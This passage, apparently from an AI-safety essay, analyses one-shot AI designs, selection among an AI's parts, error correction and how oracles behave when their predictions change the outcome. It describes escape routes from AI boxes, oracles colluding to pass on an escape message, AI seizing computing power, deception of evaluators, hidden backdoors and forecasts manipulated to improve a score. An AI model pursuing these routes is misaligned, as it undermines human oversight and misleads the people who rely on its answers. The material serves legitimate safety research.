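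The variant has to stay hidden for all that time, though. To make the Earth uninhabitable, it must eventually change the air, the water or the temperature, or take over land, all of which are easy to measure. An AI that can't recognise the faulty code could still trace the damage to the factory that caused it. The danger is greatest for effects that are hard to reverse by the time anyone can measure them. Ellen argues that such effects will exist, because harm can multiply in the time between detecting a problem and correcting it. This is plausible for some effects, but someone would have to show it for particular ones.

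The checking system also has to survive. Ellen compares the controls that people would build into an AI to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. The controls use up resources and hold back growth, so parts without them would spread. Petillo compares the problem to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but some get past it and kill the host. He leaves open whether an AI would do better than the body because it is intelligent, or worse because it is larger and more complicated.

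To test this, suppose in the same illustration that checking uses 1% of each part's resources, so a part that loses its checker gets copied 1% more. The parts also check each other, and when nearly all of them have working checkers, they delete 2% of the non-checkers per generation. This rate falls in proportion to the share of parts that have working checkers. Non-checkers then decline while they are rare, but if they ever exceed about half the population, they grow until checking has disappeared. If the checkers can delete up to 50% per generation, non-checkers take over only once they exceed about 98% of the population.

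Gradual selection would therefore find it very hard to wear down strong mutual checking. A shared fault could do it at once. If one bad software update switched off every checker, the population would pass the threshold in a single step, however good the checks had been the day before. Someone reviewing a successor system should therefore ask whether its checkers run the same code, take the same updates and have the same blind spots. They should also ask whether anything outside the copied population, such as a read-only reference version, can restore the checkers after they fail. (Whether error-correcting codes can keep a successor intact is a separate dispute.)

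### What selection theory predicts for AIs that design AIs

Biologists have a general formula for combining selection with changes between parents and offspring. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from this formula, the *Price equation*, and then builds a model of AIs that design their own descendants. For any trait z, the equation gives:

change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + E_sel[z′ − z]

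Here f is a type's *fitness*, or rate of reproduction, f̄ is the population's average fitness, and z′ is the expected trait among a parent's offspring. The first term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait reproduce more. The second is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by how much each parent reproduces.

In these terms, Landry and Ellen expect the first term to win in the end. Leake expects a capable AI to control the second term by designing each new part to differ from its predecessor only in ways the AI chose. In biology the second term comes from random mutation, whereas an AI that designs its successors could make large changes in a chosen direction in one generation. Harris shows that fitness need not rise when programs design their successors. If each program designs one successor and every successor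 reproduces less than its parent, fitness can fall towards zero.

This counts against the idea that growth must always win, but Harris also proves a result that favours Landry's side. If fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach. Leake relies on faithful copying to keep a successor stable, which also preserves any variant that spreads well. Selection has no variation to act on if all of an AI's copies are faithful, but it may have enough even when nearly all of them are.

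Selection can also favour a type that reproduces more slowly but whose descendants survive more kinds of change. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. A part that spreads quickly but breaks when anything changes could lose to a slower part that keeps working. Petillo's claim that an absolute focus on growth beats a partial one is therefore too simple.

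In Harris's model, humans still decide how much computing each program's descendants get. This assumption fits the present much better than a future in which AI runs its own factories. In the nearer term, if humans allocate computing partly by judging the AIs, and deceiving the judges adds to an AI's fitness, selection increases both real ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing by performance on well-defined tasks instead. His model leaves out communication between AIs, and its AIs can't adjust their designs in response to what other AIs or people do.

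Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, is also concerned with selection that people still influence. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AIs may persist better if they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. His 2024 lecture slides of the same title give the argument in three steps: natural selection produces selfish behaviour, it may become a dominant force in AI development, and future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies. Competition drives this process because developers who hold back can lose to those who don't.

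The post *4 types of AGI selection and how to constrain them* lists machine learning, human tinkering, competition between institutions, and selection among an AI's components. The difference between the last two matters because people can change the rules of competition. Hendrycks proposes careful design of AIs' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. *AI and Evolution*, a summary of his paper, expresses optimism that care and prudence can avoid the bad outcome. Landry and Ellen think nothing can prevent that outcome once self-sufficient AI exists, so they want nobody to build it. Evidence that competition makes companies cut corners supports Hendrycks's argument, but it doesn't show that components inside a single well-run AI would escape its control.

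### The estimate of under 500 years

Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of a self-sufficient AI would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen gives four reasons for expecting this selection to work much faster than the evolution that led to humans, which took 3.7 billion years. Machines could reuse existing functions instead of starting from scratch. Standard hardware lets code spread quickly. Factories make components in days to months, while people take decades to grow up. Present conditions on Earth are further from what machines need than from what living things need, so the machines would change more.

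All but the last are good reasons to expect selection among machines to be faster than selection among animals. The last could be a reason to expect it to be slower, since a bigger change would normally take longer. None of them supports a figure of 500 years rather than 50 or 5,000, because Ellen gives no rate at which harmful variants arise, no copying advantage and no rate of removal.

In the illustration, the outcome depends heavily on those missing numbers. With a 1% advantage and no correction, the variant reaches even odds in under four years if a generation lasts a day, about 116 years if it lasts a month, and about 1,390 years if it lasts a year. With monthly generations and an advantage of only 0.1%, it takes about 1,150 years. If checks delete 2% of the variant in every generation, it never reaches even odds.

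## Building a system that acts once: the conditions

Leake expects a one-shot AI to use its single action to design a successor that can restrain selection. Leake gives two reasons for the first system to stop after one action, even if its successor will run for centuries: a one-shot AI is complete, and it is simpler.

### Completeness and simplicity

Leake calls one-shot AI "complete", meaning that it can produce any behaviour a continuous AI can, because its one action can be the code of a continuous AI with an instruction to run it. Leake suggests in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* that the action could be a Linux command, which a computer then executes.

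The argument is correct, as long as somebody runs the output. An agent is a function from histories to actions, a program can express such a function, and a single output can be any program. But writing the function in advance is harder than acting step by step. Suppose a task takes ten actions, and one of two possible observations follows each action. A continuous AI makes ten choices, while an AI writing a program that covers every case must make 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. A good general rule may cover most cases, but the AI has to find that rule before it has seen any of the observations. Leake concedes that building an AI smart enough to do this might take more work than building one that updates its beliefs as it goes, but hopes that designers can give the AI starting assumptions that point it towards designing another AI.

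An earlier post by Leake, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, argues for a more modest version of the idea, in which one decision is enough if that decision can be to run the same AI again with different inputs.

The argument from simplicity builds on Demski and Garrabrant's contrast between Alexei, the video-game player, and Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Current theories of rational choice mostly describe agents like Alexei. A continuous AI is in Emmy's position from the start, because its actions can damage or change the machine it runs on. Leake wants to make the first AI like Alexei and leave it to solve Emmy's problems when it designs the successor.

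### The question put to the AI

Leake does this by asking the AI which output would lead to the best world. In symbols, it has to find the output *a* that maximises

Σ_W K(W) · U(W(a))

Here *a* is a string of bits. W is a program that takes *a* and computes everything else that happens, so it describes a possible world with a gap where the output goes. W(a) is the resulting history of the world, a computation that never halts. U scores how good that history is, from 0 to 1. K(W) is a simplicity weight, larger for worlds that a shorter program can describe. Σ adds the weighted scores over all possible worlds.

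Suppose there are only two possible worlds, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. One output would score 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, for a weighted total of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Another would score 0.7 in both, for a total of 0.7, so the AI picks the first output. If the AI is actually in the second world, its output scores 0.1 and it never finds out.

A one-shot AI needs the relevant information in advance because, unlike a continuous AI, it can't look around before committing itself. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson therefore plan to give it a fixed set of observations. These would probably include Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, a copy of a language model, an explanation of the whole plan, and the AI's own code.

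The sum covers whole histories, so it also counts whatever happens to the successor. If a fault in the successor's hardware would make it harmful after 300 years, that harm is part of W(a) and lowers the output's score. An AI that answers the question well must therefore design a successor that can deal with such faults, even if nobody has told the AI that it exists in a world.

*Embedded Agency (full-text version)* divides the difficulties an agent faces as part of the world into four problems: decision theory (how to choose), embedded world-models (how to model a world bigger than itself), robust delegation (how to build a successor that keeps to its goals) and subsystem alignment (how to stop its parts from working against each other). Leake is confident that most of this can be left to the AI but is less sure about decision theory, because the right answer there also depends on how people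 phrase the question.

Handing the problems to the AI doesn't solve them, because people who don't know how to make a successor keep to its goals will struggle to tell whether the AI has found a way. The sum is also impossible to compute exactly, so the AI has to guess. Leake fairly points out that people make reasonable guesses about what a friend is thinking without simulating the universe from the Big Bang, but has published no design for an AI that could guess as well as the plan requires.

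### Where the values come from

Nobody can write down U either, so Leake proposes getting it from a person through a question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). Before the AI exists, a user generates a large file of random data and reads it. The proposal then defines mathematically what the user would have answered if the file had contained a real question, such as a request for a good way to score actions. If the user needs more time, they can pass their notes on as the question for another imagined interval, and repeat this until they declare the work finished. The result is a formula that gives every possible action a score, and the AI has to guess which action scores highest.

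An AI that could question a living user might influence them to give whatever answer made its job easiest. Here, the interval is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't change what happened in it. But the mathematics also has to identify the right user among all possible worlds. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* warns that it might instead identify question-answerers in the future, whom hostile AIs could create in large numbers to steer the result. Those AIs' actions would then feed back into the definition of the goal. Leake and Persson therefore require the question to come before a second file, which the team would create just before launch.

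### Six conditions

A more ordinary one-shot AI needs none of this. Suppose an engineering firm wants a program to compute for a week and then print a drawing of a bridge. The firm has to meet six conditions to keep the program out of any feedback loop.

1. The AI has only one output channel. If it can also reach a network, or send signals by misusing its hardware, it can act through those routes before it prints anything. Even a progress log is an output if the engineers read it and respond by giving the program another day.

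2. The AI observes nothing after it acts. A program that learns that the engineers rejected its drawing, and can then print another, is a continuous AI with a slow loop.

3. Nobody updates or reselects the AI on its results. If the firm retrains the program on how its bridges turned out, or keeps whichever of three programs won the most contracts, the results of one drawing affect the next.

4. The AI doesn't influence the world while it computes. Otherwise it can change its own inputs before it takes its official action.

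5. No other runs share its results. If the firm designs fifty bridges and adds the earlier drawings and inspection reports to each new input, the fifty runs form a chain that acts and observes like a continuous AI.

6. Its objective doesn't reward breaking these limits. If the program's score depends on whether the engineers approve the drawing, it gains by finding a way to influence them, and the other precautions have to withstand a system that is looking for gaps.

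A design can break the fourth condition in ways that are easy to miss. Leake and Persson suggest that some observations, instead of being downloaded in advance, could be entries in a table that the AI's computer fills in from the internet when the AI looks them up. They say that the AI couldn't observe any changes, because each entry stays the same once filled in. But a request for a web page is an output. If the AI requests a search page with a message in the search box, and then requests a page that lists recent searches, the second entry contains the effect of the first request. The loop is then closed even though no entry changes. Using a copy of the internet made before the launch avoids this.

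Copies of the AI make the fifth condition harder to meet even if they never communicate. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* points out that an environment much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, in which case the agent no longer has well-defined inputs and outputs. If two investment firms run the same deterministic program on the same question, both get the same plan, which may fail because both firms are carrying it out.

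Leake has a partial answer to the sixth condition. In QACI, a mathematical formula fixes the score of every action. The formula takes no input from the world, so nothing that happens after launch can raise a score. The AI therefore has no reason to tamper with its scoring, whereas a system scored by users' ratings might. The AI may still have a reason to seize more computers, because extra computing power would improve its guess about which action scores highest. Leake accepts this, and expects such an AI to take over the world for its computing power if it could. So the plan also needs *boxing*, meaning barriers that block every effect of the AI except its output.

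### What the conditions don't cover

Leake also says the AI must be *inner-aligned*, meaning that it really pursues the objective its designers gave it. In Leake's narrow version, the AI only has to do its best to answer a maths problem and pursue no other goal. Leake thinks this is still hard, though easier than making an AI that acts well in the world from the start.

If inner alignment fails, the output can be catastrophic even when all six conditions hold. Boxing blocks every route out of the AI except the one to a computer that will run whatever the AI produces. An AI with a goal other than the intended one can therefore write a successor that shares its goal, without needing to escape. The inputs that Leake and Persson want to supply also make boxing harder, because the AI's own code and a description of the plan would help it find weaknesses in the box.

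One commenter on the dialogue objected that an AI under so many constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked at all. The commenter would prefer a system that starts working gradually, whose abilities people can increase only as far as necessary. This is a serious objection to a one-shot design, because doing so means running the system several times and adjusting it after each result, which breaks the third condition.

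### The loop in the system's past

A finished one-shot AI gets no later input, but some process had to produce it. John Wentworth and Abram Demski, who both work on the theory of agents, discussed this in a comment thread. Wentworth imagined the simplest agent inside a world as a finite circuit that takes in information, calculates for a while and outputs one decision. Demski doubted that such a circuit could exist without a history, except as a "Boltzmann brain", a mind that particles form by pure chance. He thought an agent-like structure was unlikely to appear without an earlier learning process.

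Wentworth largely agreed. A cat behaves like an agent because evolution shaped it. But he argued that people could work out what cats want, and what they can learn, long before anyone knew about evolution, so researchers should understand one-shot agents first and then ask what processes produce them. Demski replied that researchers had already studied this static picture far more than the process of learning, and that cats don't get everything right on the first try.

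They disagreed about the order of research but agreed that a capable one-shot system probably has a learning process behind it, which matters more for a safety review. For current AI, that process is training, a closed loop that ends before the final run. The system's one official action can't affect the training that produced it, so the system can't drift any further.

The program still contains whatever its training favoured, though, as with the business-plan program that developers picked for its results over a year. Someone can learn a lot about Wentworth's cat by watching it for an afternoon, but a reviewer can't watch a one-shot AI take its action several times before trusting it, so they have to rely partly on the AI's history.

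Test runs are part of that history. If a team runs a program nine times, changes it after each disappointing result and calls the tenth run the only one, the team has used a feedback loop with nine rounds.

Demski also raised a more basic problem with relying on one action. No system with limited computing power can work out everything that follows from what it knows. He argued that we therefore can't expect any single decision to be correct, only that decisions will improve with practice. A one-shot AI could practise on simulated problems inside its box without affecting the outside world, but it would learn only about the parts of the world that the simulations represented accurately.

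### The loop in the successor's future

Leake argues that the first AI doesn't need to interact with the world before it acts, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could design a very robust superintelligence from limited information. Leake illustrates this with a short story, which isn't evidence, but the claim is reasonable for anything that follows from well-understood physics. It is much less reasonable for how particular people or markets will respond to something new. The superintelligence could learn that by observing, but it would then be in a feedback loop as soon as it started running.

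Leake and Ellen disagree about whether the successor would stay aligned in that loop. Leake expects the first AI to give the successor enough error-correcting codes that its copies "get corrupted approximately 0 times until heat death". An error-correcting code stores information redundantly so that a system can detect and repair damage. Ellen replied that Leake was treating such codes as magic.

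A simple code shows what each of them gets right. Suppose the successor stores three copies of every bit and goes by the majority. At each check, every copy has an independent chance of one in a million of being wrong, and the successor repairs any copy that loses the vote. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong at once. There are three possible pairs, and each has a chance of one in a trillion, so the error rate falls from one in a million to about three in a trillion:

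3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3/1,000,000,000,000

Adding copies greatly reduces the number of errors. Suppose the successor has 125 terabytes of memory, or 10^15 bits, and checks every bit once a second for a billion years. The expected number of wrong votes in that time is about 10^20 with three copies and about 0.015 with eleven. Each further pair of copies cuts the rate by a factor of at least 250,000, so even a far longer period needs only a moderate number of extra copies. The part that counts the votes needs the same protection. For random damage to stored data, Leake's "approximately 0" is a sensible engineering target.

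The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. If a faulty update writes the same wrong bit to all three copies, the vote is unanimous but wrong. If only 1% of errors are shared this way, the shared errors alone occur at a rate of one in 100 million, more than 3,000 times the calculated rate of three in a trillion, and adding copies doesn't reduce them.

A flaw in the original design is also a shared error. If the first AI gave its successor a slightly wrong goal, error correction would preserve that goal for as long as the successor ran.

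Ellen's main argument is that each level of a system has its own kind of error, so protection at one level is little evidence that the next is safe. Redundant copies repair a flipped bit. Checksums, short numbers calculated from the data, detect damage to a message sent between machines. Neither stops a malicious program that arrives intact, so people use virus scanners, which recognise known threats. A neural network can have a hidden fault that a virus scanner won't find. Ellen cites research showing that an attacker can hide a backdoor, a trigger for bad behaviour, so well that finding even one input that exposes it is computationally infeasible.

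The problem is worse for a successor that learns. An error-correcting code that restored every bit to its value at launch would erase everything the successor had learned. To correct errors in what it learns, the successor must distinguish new truths from new mistakes, which no bit-level code can do. The designer could freeze the goal and the learning rule and let only the knowledge change. That would protect the text of the goal, but the successor's understanding of the goal's terms could still shift as it learned.

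Ellen goes too far in arguing that monitoring a piece of code always takes more code than the piece itself. In Ellen's own example of checksums, 32 bits can be enough to check whether a message of thousands of bits has changed. Ellen's argument is stronger for checking that a piece of code is *harmless*, because the code's effects depend on the other code and the surroundings it interacts with.

Ellen also says that a successor can't pause all its code for inspection, because the inspector is part of the running code, and that it can't learn the full effects of new code without running it alongside the rest. Software teams today have the second problem and reduce it by trying new code on a separate test system, which finds many faults but not all.

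Leake is right that a successor could keep its stored code intact for a very long time, but as Ellen argues, this wouldn't keep it aligned. Neither has shown whether some other method could keep it aligned. That depends on whether the successor's checks can keep up with selection among its parts, and we can't determine that from any code for storing bits.

### Which outputs keep the benefit

What happens after the first system stops depends on what it printed.

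| Single output | What runs afterwards | Is the benefit of acting once kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of a theorem that people chose | Nothing | Yes |
| A fixed design that humans inspect, such as a bridge | The bridge, which doesn't act on observations | Yes, unless the results go back to the AI |
| A controller with a fixed rule, such as a thermostat's | A closed loop that doesn't learn | Partly |
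| An instruction to run the AI again on new inputs | The same AI, over and over | No |
| The code of a continuous AI | An agent that acts, observes and usually learns | No |

A proof is the best case because a small, simple program can check every step. The checker doesn't need to know why the AI chose that proof or what the AI wanted. A bridge is harder to check, since a drawing can contain a weakness that the engineers don't recognise. But it won't respond to their attempts to find the weakness, and they can measure the finished bridge and strengthen it without telling the AI. (A forecast looks just as inert as a drawing, but people who read it may change the outcome.)

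One-shot AI is complete because it can output the code of a continuous AI, but running that code brings back the feedback loop. Leake can correctly claim both completeness and the absence of a loop for one-shot AI in general, but no single output has both. A reviewer who receives such code has to treat the successor as a new system and search for its return paths, as they would for any other continuous AI.

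In this case, acting once still gives people one chance to stop the successor, because its code exists before it does anything. They can hold the code back, read it and refuse to run it. Leake and Persson don't use that chance, because in their plan a computer simply executes the action. Adding a human check would be easy, but it might not achieve much. Ellen quotes a warning by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that people can't tell from the output of a very capable AI whether its consequences will be good. The warning applies most to a million lines of code written by something smarter than the people reading them, and much less to a short program with a narrow job. This is a good reason to ask a one-shot AI for the smallest useful output.

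## Asking for one prediction when the answer changes the outcome

Even a single forecast from a one-shot AI can create a feedback loop. People read the forecast, and what they do next can change the outcome it predicts. The correct forecast then depends on the one the AI gives.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Announcing a 10%, 80% or 90% chance would make that the actual chance, but 80% is unstable. In Heitzig's formula, announcing 81% leads to a chance slightly above 81%, and announcing 79% leads to one slightly below 79%. An AI that started slightly off 80% and kept correcting its answer would therefore end up at 90% or 10%.

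All three are *self-consistent answers*, predictions that are still correct after people read them and react. If g(p) is the chance of success after the AI announces p, then p is self-consistent when g(p) = p.

Economists argued about such forecasts long before AI. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 claim that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that self-consistent forecasts exist. For a single probability, such a forecast is a point where the curve g(p) meets the line g(p) = p. The curve can't start below 0 or end above 1, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the line at least once. It can also meet the line several times, as it does for the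 startup.

Perdomo proves that a developer can efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes they produce, even if people respond abruptly, but also shows that these predictions can be poor. Suppose announcing 50% gives an event a 50% chance of happening, while announcing 99% would make it nearly certain. An AI that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its forecast to tell whether the event will happen.

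### How a score can reward a more predictable world

Suppose the developers score the AI by its squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If it announces p and the chance of success becomes q, the expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The last term measures how far the announcement is from the true chance. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is largest when q is 0.5. If the announcement can't change q, the AI can lower the error only by being honest. If it can, the AI can also lower the error by making the outcome more predictable, as with the biased coin.

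If an answer is self-consistent, q equals p, so its expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 10%, 0.16 for 80% and 0.09 for 90%. The AI therefore scores equally well by announcing 10%, which makes the startup likely to fail, or 90%, which makes it likely to succeed, and it scores worse by announcing 80%. If the lowest self-consistent answer were 5% instead of 10%, its expected error would be 0.0475, and the AI would score best by announcing the answer that makes the startup most likely to fail.

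The best-scoring answer may not be self-consistent at all. Heitzig's formula for the startup is equivalent to

g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)

which gives these results:

| Announced chance | Chance that results | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing certain failure or certain success, although each of those answers is wrong by five percentage points.

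### Better scoring rules

A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if reporting one's real beliefs is the only way to get the highest expected score. Negative squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score that developers commonly use to train language models. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

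Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without it. They prove that for every strictly proper rule there is a situation with only one self-consistent answer in which some other answer scores higher. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also prove that if the world's response is smooth and doesn't happen to take a very special form, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent. (That proof leaves out answers that give some outcome a probability of zero.)

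The squared-error formula shows why. If an AI moves slightly away from a self-consistent answer, (q − p)² barely rises, because the square of a small number is tiny, but q(1 − q) changes roughly in proportion to the move. Unless q is 0.5 or small moves have no effect on it, the AI can always lower its expected error by giving a slightly dishonest answer in the right direction.

Oesterheld and colleagues also bound how large the lie can be:

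‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f L_G / γ

Here p is the best-scoring report, and f(p) is what the forecaster believes will happen once people have read it. L_f is the most that f can change per unit change in the report. An honest forecaster's expected score is a function of its belief, and L_G is the maximum slope of that function and γ its minimum curvature. If announcements have little influence, the AI therefore has little to gain from large lies. However, errors above 5 to 10% were common in toy simulations with a quadratic score.

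For yes-or-no questions, a designer can construct scoring rules that make the best report as close to self-consistent as they like, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. This is provably impossible in general with three or more outcomes. Even an ideal rule would leave the founder with several honest answers that lead to very different futures.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the yes-or-no case and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition between several predictors. If each predictor gains only what the others lose, none can raise its score by making the world more predictable for all of them. This works only if the predictors really compete.

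### Training on live outcomes or only on the past

Suppose a company publishes its AI's forecasts for thousands of startups, waits for the outcomes and trains the AI on the errors. Forecasts that make outcomes more predictable get better scores, so training reinforces them even if the AI has no plan to influence anything. Myopic training, which gives an answer no credit for later rewards, doesn't prevent this, because the answer that changes the outcome is also the one being scored.

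A second AI learns only from records made before its launch, which its answers never affected, so its training rewarded it only for learning what explains them, never for influencing an outcome. If the founder consults it, it may extrapolate from startups that had no public forecast. If it has also learned how investors respond to forecasts, it may work out that 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced. Its training never rewarded choosing one of these over another, so an accident of training or the wording of the question may decide which it gives. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this freedom to bring about outcomes it happened to favour.

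The second AI can still acquire the first one's incentive through an outer loop if its developers choose between versions based on the accuracy of each version's published forecasts.

### An oracle that earns rewards only for unread answers

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose two ways to make an oracle safe. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

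Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only if nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to erase the answer.
2. Usually the draw spares the answer. The operators end the oracle's run with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote.
3. Occasionally the draw erases the answer, so nobody ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the real outcome and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

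In symbols, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the actual outcome, S is the scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Manipulating readers can't pay, because an answer with readers earns nothing and an answer that earns something has no readers. The oracle's best policy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. This still depends on the automatic scorer being impossible to manipulate.

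Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read a prediction, the company made its normal profit. If people did read it, the profit became 70% of normal plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would normally make 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't, because it was predicting a world without the prediction. (The self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5.)

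Learning this way is slow. If the draw erases 1% of answers, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored cases. Each case also can't be scored until its outcome is known, which may take years for a question about a startup. Erasing 10% of answers would cut the number of questions to about 10,000, but users would go without an answer ten times as often.

The operators must also ask only questions that the automatic system can score after an erasure. For example, it can score a question about whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment even when nobody has read the oracle's prediction. After an erasure, the operators mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle could predict that they would, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

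In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds a counterfactual oracle from a different starting point. In his general approach, the system finds the best action in a model of a world designed to differ from the real one, then takes that action in the real world.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer assumes nobody reads it, which is false once the founder has read it. In Heitzig's version of the example, the founder's chance of success without any forecast is 40%, so a counterfactual oracle would report 40%. By the formula above, announcing 40% lowers the chance to about 31%.

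The objection is sound if the founder wants to know what will happen to her now. It is weaker for a health agency that asks how many people will catch flu if it issues no warning. The agency wants this counterfactual figure because it hasn't yet decided whether to issue a warning.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

The second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The idea is that a single word is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release an AI. People read every answer and the oracle earns a reward for every question, so it learns much faster than a counterfactual oracle.

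The rewards have to be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle is rewarded only for its next answer, as in myopic training. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are dangerous together even though each is harmless alone.

Two oracles can create the same problem. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message and share in the reward for escaping. The operators therefore need to verify and reward one oracle's answer before they run the next.

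Limiting the oracle to a one-bit answer makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate the founder with an argument, but the answer can still be self-fulfilling. If she asks only whether her startup will succeed, "yes" may attract the money it needs and "no" may drive that money away.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. They also suggest a way to ask which of several research projects is most promising. The operators fund the oracle's choice and, for comparison, another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. But if people work harder on a project because the oracle recommended it, the oracle will be rewarded for their extra effort too.

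### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that an oracle report a set of probabilities, using a rule fixed in advance to determine the set. This is meant to keep the oracle from choosing among several answers, any of which would come true if reported. Heitzig accepts that answers will influence people, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn.

Let f(C) be the chance of success if the oracle reports the set C. An obvious requirement is that f(C) should lie in C, but this is too weak. The set containing only 10% meets it and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 100% meets it too, and is useless. Heitzig therefore requires

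C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

A reader may narrow the report down to some smaller set C′ and act on that. The equation means that the report contains every chance that could result from a reader settling on some part of it, and nothing else. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered sets, guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports that set.

The startup gives a small worked case under three assumptions. First, the chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. Second, after the oracle announces a single number, the chance follows the formula for g, which has no jumps and never falls as the announced number rises. Third, people who hear a range react as they would to its midpoint. The third assumption satisfies a condition in Heitzig's theorem that the effect of announcing a range must lie within the range of effects that announcing its individual values would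 have.

The calculation starts from 40%, the chance if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 40% leads to a chance of about 31%, announcing 31% leads to about 23%, and the sequence continues through 17% and 14% towards 10%. If the report has to be an unbroken range, then by the theorem it runs from the starting point to the limit, so the oracle reports "10% to 40%". Announcing that range, with its midpoint of 25%, leads to a chance of about 18%. If a reader narrows the range to "30% to 40%", the chance becomes about 26%, which is outside the narrowed range but still inside the reported one.

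The report leaves out 80% and 90%, because the sequence starting at 40% never reaches them. In a variant Heitzig offers, the report must also include every self-consistent single answer, which here gives "10% to 90%". That announcement has a midpoint of 50% and leads to a chance of about 42%, so the founder's chance more than doubles if the designer chooses the variant. Heitzig acknowledges that this is a real decision. But a person makes it once, in the open, for all questions, so the oracle can't tailor it to the founder.

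The assumptions may not hold in practice. In Heitzig's worked example, a wide range unsettles people and pulls the chance back towards 40%, which breaks the condition on ranges. If the report doesn't have to be an unbroken range, the smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered isolated values up to 40%.

A more serious difficulty is that the oracle has to estimate how people would react to many reports it will never make. Only the report it makes leads to an outcome anyone can check. If its other estimates are wrong or slanted, even a perfectly neutral rule will produce a wrong or slanted answer. Heitzig lists how to estimate these reactions as an open question.

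### Keeping an answer's effects out of training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how the AI learns. Its proposed system, *Scientist AI*, is built around a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The training data record most text as a claim somebody made rather than as a fact, so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say without adopting their goals. Training pushes it towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. These probabilities don't depend on what would happen if somebody published them.

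Training is *consequence-invariant* if it never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its published answers. This rule covers the score, the way training updates the Predictor, and the choice of checkpoint. If the Predictor's answer drives the founder's investors away and the company fails, the failure can't affect the current training run, because the data stay fixed throughout the run.

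The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a published answer as an intervention, much as Ortega and colleagues proposed for a model's own actions. When asked for the chance of success if somebody publishes 90%, it can correctly give 90%, but it gets no reward for having 90% published.

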